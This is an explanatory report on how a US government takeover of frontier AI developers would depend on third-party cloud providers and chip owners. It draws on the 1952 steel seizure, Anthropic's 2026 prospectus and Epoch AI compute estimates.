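# AI developers' dependence on third-party cloud computing in a US government takeover

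## What did the 1952 steel seizure take, and how does an AI company differ from a steel company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is part of a company that runs its own data centers, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and others. A US government that wanted to take control of OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore have to extend its control to those suppliers as well.

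A government takeover of an AI company became a live political issue in 2026. Early that year the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written by a former technical employee of a frontier developer under the name jhallard, recounts what followed in February. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering private industry toward defense needs, to change Anthropic's terms of service. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from specified defense procurement. A lawyer asked whether a president could go further and take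 over such a company would start with the 1952 steel seizure case.

### Truman and the steel mills

In November 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union sought a new contract. The government controlled prices, and the companies asked it for steep increases, ostensibly to cover the new labor costs. According to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, the price office thought the request opportunistic and cut it back, and the labor talks stalled. President Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board in December, and the union held off its strike while the board worked. The union accepted the board's March recommendations, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952.

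Truman issued Executive Order 10340 at 9:50 p.m. on April 8. He directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the "plants, facilities, and other property" of the companies on an attached list, or as much of it as Sawyer thought necessary, and to keep the plants running. The list, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340* (1952), has 86 entries. It includes subsidiaries as well as parent companies, with four entries under the United States Steel name and four under Bethlehem's. It also includes companies outside steelmaking proper, such as the Tennessee Coal, Iron & Railroad Company and Pittsburgh Coke & Chemical.

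Otherwise Truman left the companies much as they were. Sawyer could set wages and conditions, the subject of the dispute. Unless he ordered a change, managers would keep collecting and paying out money in their companies' names, existing rights and obligations would stay in force, and shareholders could still receive dividends. Once Sawyer judged that the government no longer needed a plant, he was to return it to the company that had been in "possession and control" of it. He immediately called on the presidents of the seized companies to serve as operating managers for the United States, so most of the nation's steel industry began federal control under its existing management.

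The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, 1952, the US Supreme Court ruled for them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The vote was 6 to 3, with Justice Hugo Black writing for the Court, according to Annenberg Classroom.

Black reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. It had called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor emergencies. Black held that the president's command of the armed forces does not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Truman's duty to execute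 the laws did not justify the seizure either, because he was carrying out his own policy and not a law passed by Congress. Black had no doubt that Congress could authorize such a taking, but he held that the president could not order it on his own.

Courts have since leaned heavily on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential action into three categories:

1. When a president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization, his power is at its maximum. He has his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
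2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
3. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can then uphold him only by holding that Congress could not legislate on the subject.

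Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had already provided procedures for seizing property, he wrote, and Truman had used none of them.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, found no prohibition in the same statutes. Congress had ordered a military build-up and a program to hold down prices. A shutdown would have wrecked the build-up, and so would the companies' price rise have wrecked the effort to control prices. In Vinson's account, Truman took temporary possession of the mills to preserve both programs until Congress could act, reported to Congress the next morning, and promised to abide by its decision. Vinson also relied on a long record of earlier presidential seizures. His argument has force on the facts of April 1952, but six justices rejected it, and Jackson's test governs any similar attempt to seize an AI company.

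### Why the order could work as written

The justices argued about authority. They had no reason to ask whether Sawyer had seized the assets needed to control steel production, because he clearly had. The listed companies owned the mills, which turn ore, coke and scrap into steel. Whoever possesses a mill and can keep its workforce on the job decides how much steel it makes and where that steel goes. The list also included some producers of coke and iron. Customers had few other suppliers, since the government had taken most of the industry at once.

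Events after the ruling support this. Once the owners had their mills back, the workers went on strike for 53 days. The government had benefited from holding the mills and being able to set wages, and it lost both when it returned the mills.

### What an AI company is made of

An AI model like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A company trains the model by running a huge quantity of text and other data through it on specialized chips for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use computing capacity, known as compute.

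The comparison with steel starts to weaken here. A steel beam remains usable without the mill that rolled it, but a model produces answers only when someone asks for them, and each answer takes additional compute. A developer that lost its machines would therefore have nothing to deliver the next day, however good its model.

The machines sit in data centers. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing capacity in data centers that it owns or leases. The largest cloud and data-center companies go by the name of hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. (Meta is there for its size. It built its data centers mainly for its own products.)

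Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, for a public share offering, is the best source on how much of its operation a frontier developer owns.

Anthropic owns its cash, model weights, code and data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, puts the cash at $131 billion. jhallard calls assets like the weights, code and data digital capital, and includes datasets, training routines, architectural details and software for testing models. Digital capital is the closest equivalent to a steel company's own furnaces, except that it can be copied.

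Seizing a company does not give the government ownership of its staff. That was true of steelworkers too, but jhallard argues that AI research has no settled recipe and that the knowledge of a handful of researchers can separate a leading company from a middling one. Much of that knowledge has never been written down. Many of these researchers are rich, California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and a rival will hire them. A commerce secretary today could make Anthropic's executives operating managers for the United States, as Sawyer did with steel executives in 1952, but could not make researchers stay or try hard. jhallard is an insider who claims no legal expertise, and the argument rests on an invented scenario, so it is better evidence of how such companies work than of what a government would do. jhallard also expects the argument to weaken as developers automate more of their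 own research.

The steel comparison fails most plainly on compute, which Anthropic mostly has through contracts. jhallard sees a real likeness between AI developers and heavy industry because the developers control land, buildings, power and chips on an enormous scale, but "control" overstates Anthropic's position. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists two of its contracts: an agreement to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and arrangements worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, that run into 2029. The SpaceXAI capacity alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is delivered.

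The total value of Anthropic's computing commitments is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted it from the public filing. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, which includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. By either figure, Anthropic has promised its suppliers several times the cash it holds. In return, it gets to use machines for a period of years, but the suppliers still own them.

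Anthropic has no single building that plays the role a mill did for Bethlehem Steel, and its rented computing capacity is not neatly divided between making models and selling them. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) found that $2.4 billion of this was spent on serving customers, and that most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

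Anthropic's customers brought in $16.3 billion of revenue in the same six months. Kahn (2026) points out in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay its suppliers, while its customers can leave at any time. Steel buyers in 1952 had hardly any mills left to turn to, but a business that disliked dealing with a government-run Anthropic could move to OpenAI or Google, unless the government had taken those as well.

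### Four things people call a takeover

In this debate, "nationalization" covers at least four kinds of action, which differ in law and in what they would give the government.

In a seizure, the government takes possession or direction of private property, whether or not it takes title. Truman took possession of the steel mills but did not take title. Justice William Douglas, concurring in *Youngstown*, wrote that a permanent taking would amount to nationalizing the industry and that a temporary one falls short of that, although the government must pay even for a week's possession. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) proposes seizing the AI companies permanently and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare".

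**Purchase of ownership.** In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) applied the word "nationalize" to such stakes, but a shareholder does not possess the company's property and may be unable to direct the company. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, so a government could hold many of its ordinary shares without controlling it.

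Under a **compulsory order to supply**, a company keeps its property but must do work for the government. A company that receives a rated order under the Defense Production Act has to accept it and fill it ahead of its other business. The Pentagon's threat of February 2026 falls into this category. A compulsory order can also lead to a seizure. In *Youngstown*, Justice Tom Clark pointed to a 1948 statute that let the president order goods for the armed forces and then take the plant of a producer who refused or failed to deliver. Clark voted against Truman partly because Truman had made no effort to use that statute.

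**Informal pressure** means that officials make their wishes known and leave the company to work out the consequences of refusing. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models and regular consultation before major launches, whether or not any rule requires it. Suppliers can also play a part. In a 2026 dispute over Fable 5, an Anthropic model for general release, the government brought about a temporary restriction on access, reportedly after Amazon's cloud business warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards. The supply-chain-risk designation is harder to classify because it is a formal finding, but it penalized refusal without taking property from Anthropic or ordering any work.

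The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will tighten its control over AI developers in stages and seize them outright only as a last resort in a crisis. Events so far fit that forecast, though they cover less than a year. Truman's seizure worked while it lasted because the steel companies named in his order had their own furnaces. If a similar order named Anthropic, the Secretary of Commerce could claim its weights, code and cash. But Anthropic gets its computing power through contracts with Amazon, SpaceX and other companies that the order would not name, so an order addressed only to the developer might not be enough.

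## Who owns the data centers and chips that AI developers use?

Truman's order seizing the steel mills included a list of the companies that owned them. A president who wanted to seize the machines behind OpenAI or Anthropic would need a similar list, but no public register provides one. The nearest substitutes are two datasets from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of which companies own the world's AI chips, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use.

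### The owners

Epoch AI bases its ownership figures on the number of AI chips that the main makers have sold. It divides these among buyers using chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Because chips differ in speed, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. For example, the TPUv7, a recent version of the tensor processing unit (TPU) that Google designs, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, and many of the purchase figures are also uncertain, so Epoch runs its model repeatedly with different plausible values and publishes the median result with a range.

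Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. In an earlier edition, Epoch put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The method could easily account for the difference, because Epoch has to estimate each company's purchases and considers Oracle's purchases before 2025 among its least certain inputs.

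A court would want more exact evidence of ownership. Epoch AI applies no strict legal or financial test of ownership and advises against using its figures to work out a company's assets. When a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, the dataset counts them as the provider's. Some of those machines may belong partly to the company that built the data center or to outside investors, and lenders may have a claim on them as collateral. Microsoft even rents some of the capacity it rents out to others. The 71 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to who legally owns the machines, though it is a good guide to which companies possess them. It also doesn't show which machines are in the United States.

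### The users

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published the size of its computing fleet over time, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from those figures, using the power draw of Nvidia's hardware and assumptions about which chip models OpenAI had. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16 billion by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar estimate.

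The evidence for the other developers is weaker. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, but this is a rival's guess. Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana, provides firmer evidence, since Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips there. It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's hardware goes to their AI divisions, so the estimates for those two have wide ranges.

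| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
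| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought roughly 20 million worldwide by then. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used a little under 40 percent of them. A government that took everything the five big owners hold would therefore get many machines unrelated to frontier models.

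These figures also leave out the machines that cloud providers operate to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers through hosted model services such as Amazon Bedrock. Epoch AI estimates that including these machines would raise each developer's total by around a quarter.

The estimates are nearly a year old, and both companies have grown fast since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic should have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute this year and hopes to double that next year, according to two people with knowledge of its plans cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

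### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI built its early models on Microsoft's cloud, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April 2026, though it still holds a license to OpenAI's models. By then OpenAI had already ordered from several other providers. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 and later raised that commitment by $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Its largest deal is with Oracle, at $300 billion over five years, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, had about $22 billion of OpenAI contracts by September 2025. OpenAI also rents from Google.

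OpenAI's deals with the four suppliers for which prices are available total roughly $710 billion. This total is less reliable than Anthropic's because it adds up announcements made at different times, and OpenAI has published no prospectus to check them against. OpenAI also announced deals in 2025 for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. Adding these to the $710 billion could count the same chips twice, since a cloud provider may buy them and rent them to OpenAI.

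For a takeover, current spending is a better guide than contract size to who supplies a developer's working machines. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers this year, a little less than Brockman's figure, most of it with Microsoft. So Microsoft probably still supplied more of OpenAI's working machines than anyone else in early 2026, even though the Oracle contract is bigger.

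### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus is much more detailed. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms of each large deal from the October filing. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the figures from the amended version of November 2, in which the commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

| Supplier | Hardware | Commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
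|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
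| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | On serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | On serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | On serious breach or missed targets; either side can end most of it if Lambda gets no site in time |
| AMD | AMD chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

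Anthropic owes the minimum sums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave the SpaceXAI agreements more easily, but IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* notes that SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then lawfully withdraw some of the machines that Anthropic depends on, for any reason.

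Anthropic uses its own software to assign work across this mix of chips, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It also means that a government that held one supplier's machines would have only part of the system.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they count different things and date from different times.

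The lowest figure, $417 billion, covers agreements with compute providers that begin in 2026 and 2027, according to UA.News. The *Wall Street Journal*'s $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covers only cloud agreements, not the Broadcom leases. Kahn puts cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, including $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, plus the Nscale and Lambda deals.

The $518 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* is the total for six partners in the confidential draft: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business and $20 billion for AMD. The total excludes Nscale and Lambda, and Anthropic later enlarged its deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

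The $750 billion figure that circulated in October is also based on the draft prospectus. Parekh (2026) itemized it in *AI*, and up to $150 billion of it was still under negotiation. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal with a price in the public filing. The total is a range because it includes $125 billion to $150 billion of further TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

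Anthropic is often reported to have committed $200 billion to Google over five years, as in The Decoder's headline, but no single line in the prospectus matches that figure. The prospectus shows a minimum commitment of $121.3 billion over seven years. The $200 billion figure probably includes Google-designed chips that Anthropic gets through Broadcom.

Anthropic disclosed its missing total, $895.4 billion, on November 2. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. Infobae, which counts only the future TPUs, puts the excluded amount at $125 billion to $150 billion. The AMD agreement, which also has no fixed price, probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

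The latest figure is $900.9 billion, from a November 10 amendment, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It is the best total available because it comes from the company, but much of it may never result in machines. Of the November 2 total, $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, a finished site or a regulator's approval, which leaves about $682 billion.

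For a takeover, the timing of Anthropic's commitments matters more than their total, because a government that acted this winter would find most of the capacity still unbuilt. Only $70.7 billion, less than 8 percent of the total, falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion.

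Excluding AMD, the suppliers in the table account for at most about $644 billion, so at least a quarter of the $900.9 billion belongs to other contracts. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has signed dozens of these, including with data center startups and former cryptocurrency miners. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced several through the suppliers' filings. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Leases of that length would explain why the commitments run to 2045, long after today's chips have worn out. A CoreWeave deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion appears in a company press release but in none of its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

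Anthropic's list of suppliers also changes quickly. When demand exceeded the compute it had under contract in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion more through short-term contracts. Officials who wanted a full and current list would probably have to get it from Anthropic.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and holds an economic stake of roughly 9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). These stakes give the suppliers little formal power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more practical influence as sellers of Anthropic's models, because their cloud customers brought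 in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

### The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas

Stargate is a $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI, with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as partners. At its first site, in Abilene, Texas, several companies have claims on the same machines. The companies described most of this arrangement in announcements in 2024 and 2025.

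Lancium, a company that prepares sites with large power connections, supplied the campus. The campus gets its electricity from the Texas grid and from gas turbines on the site.

Crusoe, a data center developer, designed eight buildings with about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. It financed them through a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan Chase led the lending.

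Oracle rents the buildings on a long lease, fills them with Nvidia chips, and runs the machines as a cloud service. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about 400,000 chips for roughly $40 billion, a press figure rather than an Oracle disclosure.

**Tenant.** OpenAI buys the computing from Oracle.

An order that named only OpenAI would cover its contract with Oracle, but none of the underlying assets or agreements. An order that named Oracle would cover the chips and the lease on the buildings, which are probably what a government would want most, but the landlord, the lenders and the power supplier would keep their own rights. Epoch's dataset counts all of this simply as Oracle's compute.

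In some newer arrangements, a separate company owns the chips and leases them to the developer. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic's partners announced a $63 billion deal of this kind on October 26, 2026. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. What appears to be an earlier company of the same kind has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece this together from four other companies' filings. Broadcom is first in the table of Anthropic's suppliers, but an order that named Broadcom would not cover chips it had already sold to such a company.

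### Developers inside a company that owns data centers

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to companies that own data centers and chips. An order naming the parent company would therefore cover both the developer and most of its hardware, as Truman's order did with the steel companies. It would also cover much of the parent's other business.

About half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic, and businesses that use Google's own models. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's non-frontier systems, such as those that recommend content. Epoch AI's best guess is that developing and running DeepMind's models takes slightly under half of the total. A government could not simply seize "DeepMind's data centers", because Google decides month to month which of its machines DeepMind uses.

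Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has no cloud business, so outside tenants would complicate a takeover less. Meta used about half of its compute for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates for mid-2025. From late 2025 it also signed large deals to rent cloud capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and as that capacity arrives it will use much more compute than it owns. Even a takeover of every Meta data center would then leave some of its AI work on other companies' machines.

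SpaceXAI comes closest to owning its computing infrastructure the way a steel company owns its mills. Before SpaceX acquired it, the company, then called xAI, was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, although outside investors have a share in some of its data centers. Its two main sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had computing power equivalent to about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

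In May 2026 SpaceX began renting Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. The first contracts came to $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced. Amendments have since raised the monthly payment to about $3.1 billion, due in full from December if SpaceX delivers on time. SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", and a source told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

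A government that seized SpaceX's data centers to control SpaceXAI would also hold machines that run Anthropic's models. Anthropic has the use of all of Colossus 1, but SpaceX owns it, so seizing Anthropic would not give the government those machines.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to own

Both companies want more control over their hardware, and Anthropic has gone further. Reuters reported that Anthropic told investors it is moving from a cloud-only model toward leasing dedicated data centers and chips directly, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of a data center, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. One reason Anthropic gave for the change was its dependence on cloud companies that are also its rivals.

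Anthropic is still some way from owning its data centers and chips outright. It has bought some data center equipment to speed up construction, and the *Financial Times* reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify it. But Anthropic leases the chips, which are the most expensive part, and the lessor keeps title to them. Leasing chips instead of buying cloud services could still matter in a takeover. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Anthropic buys a service and the provider decides which machines deliver it, whereas a lease gives Anthropic rights over particular equipment. A government that stepped into Anthropic's place would therefore have a stronger claim to use the leased chips, though the firms that run the buildings would still have physical control of them.

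OpenAI is developing its own chips with Broadcom. The Information reported that the project has hit an $18 billion financing snag because Broadcom will not finance production unless Microsoft agrees to buy roughly 40 percent of the chips. Under those terms, Microsoft would own a large share of the chips that OpenAI is developing to reduce its dependence on suppliers.

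## What would a government need to hold in order to control a developer?

Which companies a government order must cover depends on what the government wants from the developer. "Control" can mean stopping training, obtaining a copy of the weights, keeping existing models running, training the next model, or denying the models to everyone else. A government that only wanted to halt a dangerous training run at OpenAI might never have to contact cloud providers like Microsoft or Oracle, but if it wanted OpenAI's next model, it would depend on such companies for years.

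### Whose help each aim requires

Stopping training is the easiest form of control. A training run is a job on a large group of chips, and if the developer obeys the government, its engineers can halt the job quickly without anyone else's help. If the developer refuses, the cloud provider can shut down the machines. The power company could also shut them down, but it would probably have to black out a whole site, including other customers' machines.

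The weights are a file, so one person with the right access can hand over a copy. To use it, the government also needs the software that runs the model and a few engineers who know that software. jhallard expects a model obtained this way to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months. The copy also keeps the behavior its developer trained into it. In jhallard's invented scenario, the Pentagon gets Anthropic's latest model and finds that it refuses tasks that appear to be for automated killing or domestic surveillance. Removing those refusals takes more training, so the government still needs the developer's staff and machines.

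Keeping existing models running takes working hardware and electricity around the clock, and engineers to fix faults. Running models takes far less computing than developing new ones. Serving customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. A government that wanted the models only for its own agencies would probably need much less computing than that.

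Training the next model requires help from the developer's researchers, who have to decide what to try, and from the suppliers of chips and power. Most of the computing capacity that Anthropic has ordered for future models does not exist yet, so chipmakers still have to deliver the chips, and utilities or gas turbines still have to supply the power.

Denying the models to everyone else is difficult for a different reason. The government has to deal with every company that holds a copy or has a right to use one, and missing one defeats the purpose. Researchers could also leave and build something similar elsewhere.

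| Aim | Developer's management | Cloud provider | Chip supplier | Power supplier | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Enough if it obeys | Needed if the developer refuses | Not needed | Last resort | A few, to halt the jobs |
| Obtain a copy of the weights | The simplest source | Possible second source if it hosts the model | Not needed | Not needed | A few, to hand over the file and explain the software |
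| Keep existing models running | Needed for accounts and software | Needed every day | Replacement parts | Needed every day | An operations team |
| Train the next model | Needed | Needed for years | Needed for new capacity | Needed for new capacity | Leading researchers as well as engineers |
| Deny the models to everyone else | Needed | Every provider that hosts the model | Not needed | Not needed | Must not leak the weights or rebuild the model elsewhere |

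### How the developer and the provider divide control

A cluster is a group of chips joined by a fast network so they can work on one job. When a developer rents one, it usually controls the accounts used to manage who can log in, the encryption keys that protect its stored files, and the scheduling software that assigns jobs to chips. The provider controls the building and runs the network and the power supply. Its technicians replace failed parts, and it can suspend the developer's account.

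Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, leaves customers responsible for securing and backing up their own data. In its standard agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to look at a customer's content except to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order, and to tell the customer about such an order unless the law forbids it. A valid order therefore overrides the privacy promised to a developer that stores its weights with Amazon.

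Encryption gives stronger protection, because someone who holds the disk can't use a stored copy of the weights without the keys. But chips can compute only with readable numbers, so the weights are generally unencrypted in a machine's memory while the model runs. Some newer chips can shield that memory even from the company that operates the machine.

Either a developer or its cloud provider can stop the developer's model from running, so keeping it running takes both. If federal agents took over a data center but the developer kept the encryption keys to its model, the agents could switch off the machines or wipe and reuse them, but they might not be able to run the model. If the government instead took over the developer but not the data center, it could run the model until the provider cut off service.

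How much the provider controls depends on the type of rental. In an ordinary cloud service, the customer's software runs on top of the provider's. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which CoreWeave filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, is for a "Bare Metal Environment", in which the customer gets whole physical machines and runs its own software directly on them.

A developer has the least control over a hosted model service such as Amazon Bedrock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that a developer may be unable to switch the machines behind such a service to research, even when the developer earns money from them.

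### Why work doesn't move easily between chips

If one provider refused to cooperate, a government might hope to move the work to another. If both providers use Nvidia chips, the main obstacle is finding enough spare machines. Software is also an obstacle when moving between Nvidia's chips and Google's or Amazon's.

Developers write most of a model's code in general-purpose programming tools, and a compiler translates it for a particular chip. Much of the speed comes from kernels, short programs that do the heaviest arithmetic. Engineers tune each kernel to the chip's memory and how the chip moves data. They also have to split a large model across thousands of chips to suit the network between them. A kernel written for Nvidia's hardware will not run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Even with working replacement kernels, engineers must split the model up again and check that small differences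 in rounding have not harmed it. Moving a half-finished training run is especially risky because an error introduced along the way can spoil weeks of later work.

OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, so it could move its software between suppliers with few changes. Anthropic's mix of chips protects it against losing a supplier, but only while it employs people who can maintain the version of its software for each kind of chip.

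The government might also want to give seized machines to a more cooperative developer. jhallard thinks repurposing an existing data center could take only weeks if the new user can get it working, compared with months or years for new chip orders. That seems plausible for Nvidia chips, which most developers know well, but less plausible for Amazon's large Trainium site in Indiana. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI, so few engineers outside Anthropic and Amazon are likely to have trained a frontier model on them.

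### The case for stopping at the developer

A government could avoid many of these problems by changing as little as possible. An order modeled on Truman's could leave Anthropic's legal identity and contracts unchanged. Managers answering to the Secretary of Commerce would use the same accounts to run the same jobs, and Amazon and Google would still be paid. Like Anthropic now, the government would not need to own a data center.

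The cloud providers' published terms support much of this argument. They are only a guide, because large customers usually negotiate their own contracts. Any separately signed version overrides the terms published by Google Cloud (2025), and Anthropic's big supply deals clearly have special conditions. But the standard terms show which events cloud companies prepare for.

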